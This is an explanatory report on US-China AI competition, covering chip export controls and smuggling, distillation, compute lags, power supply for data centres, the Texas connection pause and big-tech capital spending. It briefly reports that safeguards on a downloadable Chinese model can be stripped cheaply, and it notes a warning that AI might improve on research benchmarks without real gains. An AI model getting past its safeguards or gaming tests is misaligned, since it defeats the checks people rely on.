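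Suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to a company with headquarters in China or another restricted country. BIS calculates a chip's score by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the limit is around 750 H100s.

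The rule also applies to chips already installed. A data centre in Malaysia may need permission to switch from local customers to a Chinese laboratory, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Companies that already supply such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. A supplier can't avoid the rule by not asking who a data centre's customers are, because the data centre's refusal to identify them counts as a warning sign. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or videos, as The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports.

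A training run that uses 25,000 such chips for four months would take more than ten years on 750. So the rule should stop Chinese companies from training frontier models in rented data centres, if BIS can enforce it. It may do less to stop them from running models there. The limit applies to a single data centre or a group of linked ones, which seems to let a company rent 700 chips at each of several unconnected sites. Chips scattered like that are of little use for a large training run, but they can run a trained model for customers.

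### Have the controls worked?

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission attributes the remaining gap in computing power between the United States and China mainly to American controls, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026). The commissioners found that China still struggles with processors, memory, chipmaking equipment and a replacement for CUDA, the Nvidia software that most AI developers use. The commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on 18 November, covers China's bid to control every layer of the AI stack in a chapter called "Silicon to Sovereignty".

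Huawei's output supports them, but Chinese companies also have less money, which may explain part of the gap. Epoch estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. Alibaba's three-year budget is small next to what American companies spend in one year. Without any controls, Chinese companies would probably have bought far more Nvidia chips, but still many fewer than their American rivals.

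Paul Triolo, a technology analyst who has long followed China, argues against the controls in *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review in mid-2025. He says they have cost the world's chip industry hundreds of billions of dollars, some of which would have paid for research, and provoked China into restricting rare earths and critical minerals. He says they have also made it harder to agree on AI safety, since Beijing has little reason to help write rules with a government that is trying to hold back Chinese companies. He also fears that if Chinese leaders believed Americans were about to reach AGI with chips from Taiwan, they might move against the island when they otherwise wouldn't.

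Triolo also thinks the military justification is weak. China's leading AI developers are civilian companies, and he says no army would send secret data to a rented data centre abroad. That is probably true, but a company can train a civilian model abroad and the army can then use it at home, as the Norinco vehicle that runs on DeepSeek suggests.

His main criticism is that the controls don't work, and his best evidence was DeepSeek's success in early 2025. That success shows that a good team can do a lot with limited hardware, but not what the same team would have done with ten times as much. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made this point at the time, saying that DeepSeek might become a closer competitor if it had unlimited computing power. Clark's argument is sound, even though Anthropic benefits from keeping such competitors short of chips.

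Controls can also make a rival build its own industry sooner. Semafor's *White House holds off on new China chip tariffs* cites reporting that the controls have hastened China's drive for self-sufficiency, with billions of dollars going into domestic technology while large parts of the economy struggle. Huawei's production will nearly double in 2026, but a third of those chips need foreign memory, so the increase doesn't show how much China can make alone. It is also unclear whether selling chips to China would slow its effort. When Washington allowed H20 sales to resume, Beijing discouraged companies from buying the chip, which suggests it may already have decided to do without American chips.

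Chipmaking equipment is probably the most damaging gap in the controls, worse than smuggled chips, because one machine can make chips for years. A House committee found that the five largest toolmakers sold China $38 billion of equipment in 2024, according to AFP's *US report says European giant, others sell to Chinese military-linked companies* (2025). China bought 70% of the advanced immersion lithography machines that ASML sold that year, up from 26% in 2022. SMIC uses these machines to make AI chips, although they aren't ASML's best. Dutch and Japanese rules allow some sales that American rules forbid, so American toolmakers complain that they lose the business while China still gets the equipment.

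Ordinary smuggling has become more expensive, with dealers in China charging up to twice the normal price, but it continues on a large scale. Prosecutors accuse several employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware to a company that passed servers on to China. The research group C4ADS (2026) found that the owners of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that imported $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia equipment between 2022 and 2025, may have ties to China. Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports.

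### From more chips to better models

If the United States has seven times as much computing power, one might expect its models to be years ahead. But a follower catches up with the leader's old position quickly when everyone is growing fast. If the leader has *R* times the follower's computing power, and the amount each can effectively use grows by a factor of *g* a year, then

lag in years = log *R* ÷ log *g*

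If both countries triple their chips each year and also learn to do three times as much with each chip, *g* is 9, and a sevenfold advantage puts the follower about 11 months behind. If China had to rely on Huawei and the gap grew to the present 25-fold difference between Huawei's and Nvidia's output, the lag would be about 18 months. These growth rates are invented, and no country puts all its chips into one model, but the example shows why a huge advantage in hardware can give only a short lead in time.

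The measured gaps are shorter still. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. That figure covers general ability and includes American open-weight models such as Meta's, so it doesn't measure China's lag. Haigh estimated a gap of four to six months for cyber operations. ChinaTalk's figure of six to seven months is for Chinese models, so it comes closest of the three to comparing countries.

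The House Committee on Homeland Security and the Select Committee on China argue that it is no longer safe to assume a six-month lead in cybersecurity. An American developer reported in September that the newest open-weight model from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous to release five months earlier. That gap is only slightly shorter than six months. The more worrying change is that anyone can download Z.ai's model and remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars.

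Part of the explanation is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers and needs very few chips. The stronger model's owner has already paid for the failed experiments. Developers often collect the answers through accounts under false names. Ten billion tokens of answers would cost $250,000 at $25 per million tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 100 billion parameters could learn from those answers with 6 × 10²¹ operations. The 750 rented H100s that the new rule still allows could finish the training in under six hours.

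A developer needs a good model before distillation can help, and building one takes far more computing than distillation does. Distillation also tends to pass on only what the teacher model showed in its answers, so it can help a country follow closely but not take the lead. The committees say much of China's apparent progress comes from distillation. They may be right, but they rely partly on American companies that want protection from copying, and outsiders cannot easily tell what the Chinese laboratories copied from what they worked out themselves.

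Chinese developers have also had to become efficient. The food delivery company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether this claim is technically plausible and how close China is to training frontier models entirely on its own hardware. If the claim is true, the controls haven't kept China from training large models, though they may have made training slower and more expensive.

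National totals can also mislead because a government can concentrate its chips. At the end of 2025, China had about three times as much computing power as Musk's company xAI. If Beijing had given a third of the country's chips to one laboratory, that laboratory would have had about as much computing power as xAI. Controls strict enough to leave China short of chips for hospitals and factories might still leave it enough for one large project.

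### Similar models, very different numbers of them

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year, but argued that this mattered less than people thought because the United States would still own far more chips. Developers train a model once and can copy it for free, but every running copy uses computing power. A country with a slightly worse model and a tenth of its rival's chips can answer the same questions, but for fewer people.

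At the end of 2025 the United States had perhaps 16 million H100-equivalents and China just under two million. If an AI agent doing office work occupied one H100-equivalent, and each country gave half its chips to such agents, the United States could run eight million agents and China fewer than one million. If Chinese engineers made their agents three times as efficient, China could run nearly three million. That would narrow the gap a lot, but the United States would still have almost three times as many agents.

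A lead in chips matters most if AI starts to do research. A laboratory with more chips can run more automated researchers and test more of their ideas, so a lead that now gives an advantage of only a few months could give a larger one each year. An intelligence explosion would increase the advantage further. Until AI can do research, the main benefit of extra chips is that more people and companies can use AI at once.

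China can get around part of this problem by giving its models away. When an American company runs a Chinese open-weight model, it usually does so on American chips, so China gains users without supplying the computing power. But Beijing can't use those chips for military planning or to design the next model.

### The countries in between

Most governments will never make an advanced chip, but they can host data centres, rent computing power from somebody else's, or do both. Hosting has become competitive. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the profits of a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries other than China, and found that speed affects profits more than anything else a government can influence. They estimate that a year's delay costs an American site about $550 million, which is more than it would lose if its electricity price doubled. A project takes about 22 months in the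 UAE, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany.

The UAE therefore came first in their ranking, before they allowed for the war with Iran. If the war delayed projects there by six months and raised some costs, the UAE would fall slightly behind the United States. A longer war could push it to sixth. Iran has publicly threatened OpenAI's planned data centre in the country, and war insurance in the Gulf now costs 19 times as much as it did before, according to one estimate.

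Phillips-Robins and colleagues want democracies to build AI projects together and approve each other's quickly. They overstate how much the countries that host AI will shape who controls it and how people use it, at least while the United States controls the supply of chips. The UAE can offer land, money and quick permits, but it can't replace its chips without American permission, and the November rule requires a licence for new ones unless everyone involved is on an approved list. The UAE does gain some leverage once the chips arrive. Its government could tax the data centre, inspect it or cut off its power, and an American company that had moved much of its work there would have to take such threats seriously.

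Europe has rich customers and the chip-equipment maker ASML, but the European Union hosts less than 5% of high-performance AI computing. Europe's publicly reported large AI data centres together seem to have less of this computing capacity than the one Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana. A European hospital that depends on American AI could lose access even if the server is in Frankfurt, because the US government can tell the American company to close the account.

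The November rule also shows that controls on China can hurt friendly countries. Chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences because BIS sees a high risk that the chips will end up in Chinese hands, though American companies that file monthly reports can still send chips to their own sites. Israeli chip designers face disruption because Israel isn't among the countries whose designers can get automatic approval to use foreign factories. Malaysia has started to cooperate, and its trade minister says data centres will have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use.

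Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* criticises the assumption that governments will readily give up sovereignty to get American technology. But for now they have little alternative. Huawei can't make enough chips for China, let alone for export to countries such as Brazil, and BIS has warned since May 2025 that using its Ascend chips anywhere may break American rules. A government that resents the American terms will probably accept them and start looking for another supplier. If China has chips to spare in the 2030s, the countries that Washington treated as smuggling risks may be among its first customers.

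## Does electricity supply limit the competitors?

Chips need electricity before they can add to a country's computing power. According to Rui Ma's newsletter, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and others say that powered buildings are becoming scarcer than chips. China has far fewer chips than the United States but more than twice as much electricity, so some people expect its power system to give it the lead that export controls have prevented.

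### What a data centre needs from a power system

A data centre needs firm supply, meaning power that is available at every hour of the year. Operators typically aim to have power at least 99.999% of the time, according to *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, a report by Spencer and Singh (2026) for the International Energy Agency (IEA). That allows about five minutes a year without power. Grids in rich countries fail for between a few minutes and ten hours a year, so operators install batteries that take over instantly and generators that can run for much longer.

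A data centre site also needs a high-voltage line with spare capacity, and transformers to lower the voltage. Before connecting the site, the grid operator has to check whether the rest of the network can carry the extra load, and may have to build new lines first. A data centre takes one or two years to build, but transformers take two to three years to arrive, and in many places a grid connection takes five to ten.

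Cooling uses a lot of power too. Spencer and Singh estimate that American data centres draw 1.30 units of power for each unit that reaches the computers, and Chinese ones draw 1.47. Nvidia's current racks draw 130 kilowatts each, and a planned version will draw 600 kilowatts in a cabinet the size of a household fridge. Racks this dense increasingly need liquid cooling.

Chips that work on the same task also start and stop together. Power use in one block of an AI data centre rose from 6 to 30 megawatts in a quarter of a second. No gas turbine can respond nearly that fast, so operators use batteries and capacitors to smooth the jumps.

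A country can therefore have plenty of electricity overall but be unable to supply a particular data centre. A data centre due to open in Virginia in March 2027 needs spare capacity by then on the lines that serve it. It can't use surplus wind power in Wyoming or a gas plant that will open nearby in 2031.

### Why companies pay for speed

Suppose a site has a capacity of 1 GW and runs at 80% of that on average. A terawatt-hour (TWh) is one gigawatt for 1,000 hours, so

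1 GW × 0.8 × 8,760 hours ≈ 7 TWh a year

At $50 a megawatt-hour, this electricity costs about $350 million a year. Spencer and Singh put the capital cost of an advanced AI data centre, including the computers, at $40 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt. Spread over six years, $45 billion comes to about $20 million a day, compared with just under $1 million a day for the electricity.

Doubling the price of power for a year would cost the owner as much as leaving the finished site idle for 17 days. Few companies buy all their chips before they have power, so a delay usually wastes less than $20 million a day, but they also lose customers and research time. Phillips-Robins and colleagues' estimate of the cost of a year's delay at an American site comes to $5.5 billion when scaled up to 1 GW. A company could pay $200 a megawatt-hour, four times the price in the example, for about five years before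 the extra cost reached that amount.

By the same arithmetic, cheap power gives China only a small advantage. Data centres there can pay less than half the American rate, according to IEEE ComSoc's *China vs U.S*, but halving the bill in the example would save only $175 million a year on a $45 billion project. The article also says that Chinese projects can go from planning to operation in months, while American ones take years. If that difference is typical, it is worth much more than the cheaper power.

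### Two very different power systems

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| **Electricity use in 2025** | About 4,200 TWh | Over 9,500 TWh |
| **Expected growth per year to 2030** | 84 TWh | 520 TWh (IEA) or 600 TWh (Chinese government) |
| **Data centres' use in 2025** | 224 TWh | 117 TWh (IEA) or 170 TWh (Chinese government) |
| **Data centres' use in 2030 (IEA)** | 426 TWh | 277 TWh |
| **Data centres' share of growth to 2030** | About half | About 6% |

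The growth forecasts come from the IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth*, and the data-centre estimates from Spencer and Singh. The American total is a government figure reported in Energy Connects' *Record US power demand brings AI-energy nexus into sharp focus*. The higher growth forecast for China comes from Xinhua's *China's annual power consumption increase to reach around 600 bln kWh* (2026), and the higher estimate for its data centres comes from Global Times' *China has 42 intelligent computing clusters with 10,000-card scale* (2026). The two estimates for China's data centres may cover different buildings. Even the higher one is less than 2% of China's electricity, while American data centres use about 5% of America's.

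China added 550 GW of generating capacity in 2025, four-fifths of it wind and solar, according to the China Electricity Council, an industry association. The United States added roughly a tenth as much. China added 75 GW of renewables in the first four months of 2026, about 71% of its new capacity, according to Global Times' *China’s national energy administration calls for stronger measures to boost new-energy consumption* (2026).

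China had 4,040 GW of generating capacity at the end of June 2026, according to Global Times' *China's electricity generation capacity hits 4.04 billion kilowatts by end-June* (2026). China Daily's *Power capacity hits 4b kW on green push* (2026) reports that this is more than the United States, the European Union, India, Japan and Russia have combined. China can't rely on all of it, since solar panels produce nothing at night. But even without wind and solar it had about 2,090 GW, a third more than its record peak demand of 1,551 GW on 14 July. That margin is comfortable, even though some of those plants are always under repair and dams depend on rain.

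Lin Boqiang, an energy economist at Xiamen University, sees the low operating hours of Chinese power plants as further evidence of spare capacity. The plants averaged 1,392 hours in the first half of 2026, 113 fewer than a year earlier. Part of that drop probably comes from the new solar farms, which lower the average because they run for fewer hours than coal plants.

China also has trouble getting power to where people need it. It wasted more than 5% of its wind and solar output in 2025, according to preliminary figures in Balkan Green Energy News. Its wind and solar farms produce over 2,000 TWh a year, so the waste came to at least 100 TWh, nearly as much as the IEA estimates all Chinese data centres used. Much of this power comes from the north and west, far from the big cities.

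China is moving some data centres west under a programme called "Eastern Data, Western Computing", and building lines to carry power east. It expects to invest more than 5 trillion yuan ($740 billion) in the grid between 2026 and 2030, or about 1 trillion a year, up from 640 billion in 2025. Its energy plan for those years is the first to include AI's demand for power, according to DIGITIMES's *China makes AI power a national priority in new five-year energy plan* (2026).

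American electricity demand is rising by about 2% a year, much slower than the 7% or so of the 1950s and 1960s. But demand had barely grown in the 15 years before this rise, so utilities and equipment makers weren't ready, and the new load is concentrated in a few places. Data centres caused about half of the increase in 2025, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*.

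### Can electricity make up for missing chips?

Ma, a technology analyst who toured Chinese AI companies, told Fortune (2025) that people there regard power for data centres as a "solved problem". She isn't an energy expert and later added the qualifier "at least for the near term", but the figures support her. The IEA expects Chinese data centres to use 160 TWh more in 2030 than in 2025, and China's total electricity demand grows by that much about every four months.

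China has ample power for AI partly because it has few chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to supply the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026. Even at 3 kilowatts each including cooling, which is a high estimate, these would draw 2.6 GW, less than half a percent of the generating capacity China added in 2025. Chinese leaders seem more worried about building too many data centres than about powering them. Xi has warned against overinvestment, and developers have cancelled many projects.

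Cheap electricity reduces the disadvantage of using inefficient chips. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei's 384-chip system used about 2.5 times as much electricity per calculation as Nvidia's equivalent. If Huawei's system ran on electricity at half the American price, the electricity for each calculation would cost only 25% more than on Nvidia's system in America, before the extra cooling. Leading AI chips have become 30% to 40% more efficient each year, so the gap amounts to about three years of progress. But cheap electricity cannot substitute for the chips that China's factories are unable to make.

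China's electricity supply would become a bigger advantage if the country had more chips. Three million Nvidia H200s, the number the Council on Foreign Relations worried about, would need only around 5 GW. China could therefore put them to use quickly, which is a reason for Washington to be careful about selling them.

The United States, by contrast, has to find more power for its data centres. Spencer and Singh expect their capacity to grow from 52 GW to 100 GW by 2030, or by nearly 10 GW a year. Memory is also a limit, because factories can supply enough for at most 25 GW of AI servers a year worldwide until the end of 2027. If American grids couldn't keep up, companies would probably send more chips to countries with spare power, such as those in the Gulf. They couldn't legally send the best ones to China, so an American power shortage would help China less than a simple comparison of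 the two grids suggests.

### Ways around the wait

Many American developers plan to generate their own power with gas turbines. xAI did this in Tennessee, where it installed more than 400 megawatts of turbines and removed some when a grid connection became available. Other developers will find this harder, because a turbine ordered now can take five years to arrive.

A site without a grid connection also needs spare turbines. If it needs ten and each is available 90% of the time, all ten will be available only 35% of the time. Spencer and Singh calculate that a 1 GW site needs 1.3 to 1.7 GW of turbines to match the reliability of a grid, and all of them would still stop if they shared a gas pipeline and it failed. With less reliable turbines, the power costs $180 to $220 a megawatt-hour, compared with as little as $60 from the grid in Texas or Louisiana. Given the arithmetic above, a company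 in a hurry might be willing to pay that.

Satellite images covering 50 GW of these projects show that work hadn't started on three-quarters of them by February 2026. Spencer and Singh expect on-site plants to cover only 6% to 13% of the growth in American data-centre capacity by 2030.

Keeping old power stations open is faster because they are already connected to the grid. According to the IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030*, American utilities have slowed coal plant closures with federal support, which, along with expensive gas, contributed to a rise in coal use in 2025. Delaying closures preserves existing capacity but doesn't add any, and old plants tend to be dirty and expensive to repair.

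Nuclear contracts get more attention than they deserve in the short run. Microsoft has agreed to buy 835 megawatts from a reactor being restarted at Three Mile Island, which should deliver power from 2027 if the work stays on schedule. Amazon has contracted for up to 1,920 megawatts from the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania, but that plant already runs, so the deal mostly changes who gets its electricity. By the end of 2025, developers had announced 45 gigawatts of small modular reactors for data centres, and the first commercial ones should start around 2030.

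Data centres had about 5 GW of dedicated battery storage in 2025, not counting their ordinary emergency supply, and may have 20 to 25 GW by 2030. Batteries can supply a site for a few hours when power is short, but power plants still have to generate the electricity that charges them. They would also make American data centres more dependent on China, which has about 99% of the world's capacity to manufacture the usual type of battery.

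The cheapest way around a shortage of grid capacity may be to use less power when the grid is under strain, and some grid operators offer earlier connections to customers who agree to do so. If a 1 GW site cut its load by half a gigawatt for 50 hours a year, it would give up 25 gigawatt-hours, about 0.4% of its annual use. This arrangement suits sites that train models better than sites that serve customers, because a company can pause a training run more easily than it can turn customers away.

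### China as a reason to hurry

Trump declared a national energy emergency on his first day back in office, in January 2025. His AI Action Plan that July said American energy capacity had stagnated since the 1970s while China had rapidly built out its grid. The same month, he ordered agencies to speed up permits for data centres that need more than 100 megawatts and for the power plants and lines that serve them, and to make federal land available.

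The administration has also used emergency powers to keep power stations open. In May 2025 the Energy Department ordered the Campbell coal plant in Michigan to continue running, eight days before it was due to close. The order could last only up to 90 days, but the department has repeatedly renewed it. Semafor reports that the push to delay coal closures is meant to help meet demand from data centres.

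Competition with China is a reasonable argument for removing duplicate reviews, but it doesn't justify every power plant. China built most of its new capacity for factories, air conditioners and electric cars, so the United States doesn't need to match it to stay ahead in AI. Faster federal permitting would also remove only part of the delay, because states and local councils decide where most power lines and data centres can go, and turbine factories are at full capacity whatever the federal government does.

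### Bills, water and the Texas pause

Opponents blocked or delayed 20 American data-centre projects worth $98 billion in the second quarter of 2025, according to a count that Spencer and Singh cite. New York imposed a year-long halt on new projects in July 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections*.

Data centres' effect on electricity bills varies from place to place. A data centre can lower prices where it helps pay for power plants and lines that would otherwise be underused, as the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* explains, but it can raise them where the utility has to build more. American wholesale prices in the second quarter of 2026 were about the same as a year earlier, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*. Bills for households near a cluster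 of data centres could still rise, because wholesale prices leave out the cost of new local lines, which regulators may spread across all customers.

On 3 August 2026 the governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, paused new connections for data centres until the state had audited them. Less than a year earlier he had called Texas the epicentre of AI. He told regulators to find out who owned and financed each project, how much power and water it would use, and how it would limit noise and other harm to its neighbours (Texas Public Radio, *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit*, 2026). The grid operator, ERCOT, postponed the study that would have allocated power to the first group of projects. Water is a particular worry in places that have had severe droughts, such as Corpus Christi.

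KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) estimates that the order could delay about 300 large data centres. News reports often said that it had stopped 1,800 projects, which is the number waiting to connect. Jacobs' *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects* says that the order exempts sites outside ERCOT's territory and those that supply all their own power. The second exemption gives developers another reason to install gas turbines, which could leave neighbours with more noise and dirtier air. The state's agriculture commissioner, Sid Miller, called the order "all hat and no cattle", meaning that it was all talk and no action.

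### Why most of the queue will never exist

*Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* (Casper, 2026) reports that the 1,800 projects in Texas had asked for 474 GW, more than five times the state's record demand of 91 GW. About 90% of that, roughly 427 GW, was for data centres. All the data centres in the world had a capacity of about 114 GW in 2025. Filling the Texan data centres with AI servers would take the world's entire output for 17 years, even if memory factories supplied as much as they now can.

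The queue grew from 63 GW in December 2024 to more than 230 GW in January 2026, and then doubled by August. A place in it costs little compared with the value of an early connection, so developers apply before they have customers or money, and often apply in several places for the same project. Some hope to sell the site once it has a connection. Developers also ask for the most power they might ever need. In one study, large data centres used only 75% of their connection capacity on average, and smaller shared ones used 57%.

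Suppose two companies each want one 1 GW campus, and each applies for a grid connection at five sites, so the queue totals 10 GW. If only one company raises the money, and its campus uses 75% of its connection, the real load is 0.75 GW. A utility that builds for 10 GW may leave its other customers paying for power stations nobody needs, but one that ignores the queue may not have enough power.

Grid operators are starting to demand larger deposits and proof that a project is ready to build. The Texas audit could also weed out projects that aren't serious, which might speed up the rest. Before the pause, the state's regulator asked 377 data-centre companies about their water and power use, and only 28 replied.

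## Does profit or state rivalry drive the spending?

Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent about half a trillion dollars on data centres and other long-lived assets in the first nine months of 2026. Unlike the electricity requests from developers in Texas, which far exceed what they will ever use, this is money already spent. If the companies are spending to beat China, the governments that started the contest could slow it down, but if they are spending to make money, the pace depends mostly on customers and investors.

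### How much there is to gain

The best-known low estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and 2024 Nobel laureate. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2025) multiplies the share of work that AI affects by the average saving on that work. He expects AI to affect about 4.6% of tasks in the American economy within ten years and to make firms about 14% more productive at them (Fortune, 2024). That would raise total factor productivity, the output a country gets from a given amount of labour and capital, by at most 0.66% over the decade. He thinks the true figure is below 0.53%, because the early evidence comes from tasks that are easy for AI to learn. *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that his estimate was still about 0.55% in June.

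In an economy the size of America's, 0.66% is roughly $220 billion a year. The four companies plan to spend more than three times that in 2026.

The gains are far larger in Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of the world economy. Investment in chips and AI research lets AI do more tasks, the extra output pays for more chips, and the cycle repeats. In *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025), Potlogea and Ho report that growth in the model can pass 20% a year once AI can do 30% of all useful tasks. When they added skeptical investors, developers who capture only part of the benefit, and displaced workers who never move to other tasks, growth still reached 12% a year once AI could do 40% of tasks.

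These estimates differ because they assume AI can do different amounts of work. Acemoglu expects AI to affect about a twentieth of tasks within ten years, while in GATE, AI can eventually do all of them. If AI halved the cost of half of all tasks, even Acemoglu's method would give a gain of 25%. Growth also continues in GATE because a country can add AI workers as fast as it can build chips, whereas a human worker takes about 20 years to raise and educate.

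Tasks that AI can't do should hold growth back. If AI did half the work in a hospital instantly and for free, and the other half took as long as before, the hospital could treat at most twice as many patients. GATE includes these bottlenecks, but Potlogea and Ho found that they slowed growth less than expected.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) compares the whole range of estimates by changing the same few inputs. In its three scenarios, GDP in 2030 is 1.6%, 8.3% or 32% higher than it would have been without AI. The lowest figure is slightly above Acemoglu's. In the highest scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, the economy grows by 15% a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Anthropic, whose research institute published the paper, gains if people expect AI to be important, but the paper doesn't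 claim that any of the scenarios is likely.

GATE should not be read as a forecast either. Its standard settings put world investment in AI at $25 trillion in 2025 and world economic growth at 23% in 2027. Potlogea and Ho call that growth rate extremely unlikely and aren't sure why real investment is so much lower. One likely reason is that the model assumes software can replace people even in jobs that would need a robot.

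### Can AI speed up its own development?

The largest estimates become more plausible if AI improves itself. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, research gets harder as people make the easier discoveries, but better AI may do more of the research. Growth becomes explosive only if AI improves faster than research gets harder.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use elasticities to measure how much improvements in AI lead to further improvements. An elasticity is the percentage change in one thing that results from a 1% change in another. Suppose a 1% improvement in AI raises research output by 0.8%, and a 1% increase in research output improves AI by 0.5%. The product of the two elasticities is 0.4, so a 10% improvement in AI leads to another 4%, then 1.6%, and so on, for a total of about 17%.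 If the product were 1 or more, the successive improvements would not shrink.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculate that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger. They also warn that AI could get better at the tests used in AI research without getting much better at other work. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) is more alarming. It notes that AI now writes most of the code at the companies that build it, and argues that AI could do most of their research within a few years.

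Research in other fields may speed up more slowly. Korinek and colleagues find that faster discovery adds well under 1% to labour productivity by 2030, even in their most extreme scenario, because laboratories must still run physical experiments. They regard this estimate as a minimum because their model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation. GATE leaves out AI's effect on other research entirely, so its very high growth figures would be even higher if that effect were included.

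*What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a research review by Imas, at first found that gains in individual workplaces weren't showing up in national figures. After a large upward revision to those figures, its March 2026 update reports the first signs of gains at the national level. That is hard to reconcile with AI having no effect on productivity, but it fits both a modest gain and the beginning of a large one.

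For a government, the important question is how fast its own economy grows compared with a rival's. Take two economies of equal size, one growing by 2% a year and the other by 10%:

1.10¹⁰ ÷ 1.02¹⁰ ≈ 2.1

After ten years, the second economy is about 2.1 times as large as the first, so it could spend twice as much on its armed forces without devoting a larger share of its income to them. But if the slower country gets the same technology after two years and then grows just as fast, the leader ends up only 16% larger. If Acemoglu is right, the economic gain would hardly justify an arms race, because a country that used AI while its rival did not would be less than 1% more productive after a decade.

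### Money spent and money promised

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) counts more than $515 billion of capital expenditure by the four companies from January to September. They spent over $210 billion of that in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. The Turkish article *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* gives a lower total of $497 billion, probably because the two counts treat leased equipment differently. The table compares the Turkish article's spending figures with the companies' plans, as Fitzgerald reports them.

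| | Spent, January to September 2026 | Planned for all of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Amazon** | $176 billion | $220 billion |
| **Alphabet** | $132 billion | $195–205 billion |
| **Microsoft** | $106 billion | $170 billion |
| **Meta** | $83 billion | $135–145 billion |
| **Total** | $497 billion | $720–740 billion |

In October Microsoft cut its spending plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity, and forecasts for 2027 are even less certain. Bank of America thinks the largest data-centre companies could spend $1.16 trillion that year, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. SpaceX, which now owns Musk's AI business, planned to invest $88 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027, according to Financial Times figures in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

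Chinese companies operate on a much smaller scale. Alibaba's AI budget is about $18 billion a year, roughly what Amazon spends in a month. Z.ai has raised only about $2 billion from investors and its stock-market listing. Chan attributes the modest size of Chinese projects partly to a lack of capital.

### What the spending has to earn

When a company buys a data centre, it spreads the cost over the years it expects to use it. This yearly cost is called depreciation. Suppose a company buys $100 billion of assets that last five years, and keeps half of its revenue after paying for electricity, staff and other running costs. Then

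revenue needed each year = ($100 billion ÷ 5) ÷ 0.5 = $40 billion

Revenue of $50 billion a year would only recover the original cost. A return of $10 billion a year to investors would raise the revenue needed to $60 billion. If the chips became obsolete after three years, the company would need $67 billion a year even with no return to investors.

The large companies rarely report their AI revenue separately, so sales of cloud computing are the best guide. Amazon's cloud business took in $46 billion in the third quarter, 39% more than a year earlier. That is about $13 billion more a quarter, or $52 billion a year. If half of Amazon's $220 billion plan goes on equipment that lasts five years and half on buildings that last 20, the formula requires $55 billion a year in new revenue. So Amazon's cloud sales are growing about fast enough to cover the cost of the assets, with nothing left for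 investors. The comparison is rough, because Amazon also builds warehouses, sells many cloud services unrelated to AI, and won't earn much from its newest chips until 2027. Even so, Amazon appears to be building to meet real demand.

Owning a data centre can be very profitable. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a full 100-megawatt site earns nearly $200 million a month at current prices, or $2.4 billion a year. Such a site costs about $4.5 billion, so by the formula above it needs to earn only $1.8 billion a year. The risk lies with the tenants, many of which are AI companies that pay partly with investors' money. Some of those investors are also the landlords. Microsoft has put $13 billion into OpenAI and sells it computing power, and Alphabet has a similar relationship with Anthropic. If the AI companies can't eventually charge their customers enough, they will stop paying the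 rent.

How much those customers will pay is uncertain. Most organisations in the SAS survey said they used generative AI, but far fewer had fully implemented it. Korinek and colleagues note that AI use has grown rapidly with little visible effect on employment, which could mean that the effect will stay small or has only just begun. Consumers may be harder to charge than businesses. Alphabet admits that it still earns less from advertising beside AI answers and its Gemini chatbot than from ordinary search links.

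### Why companies build before the revenue arrives

A company that waits for proof of demand may lose its customers to one that didn't. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that the advantage of early computing power also compounds, because a better model attracts more customers, whose money pays for the next model. Memory, transformers and turbines are scarce too, so a company that waits until demand is certain will be at the back of the queue for them.

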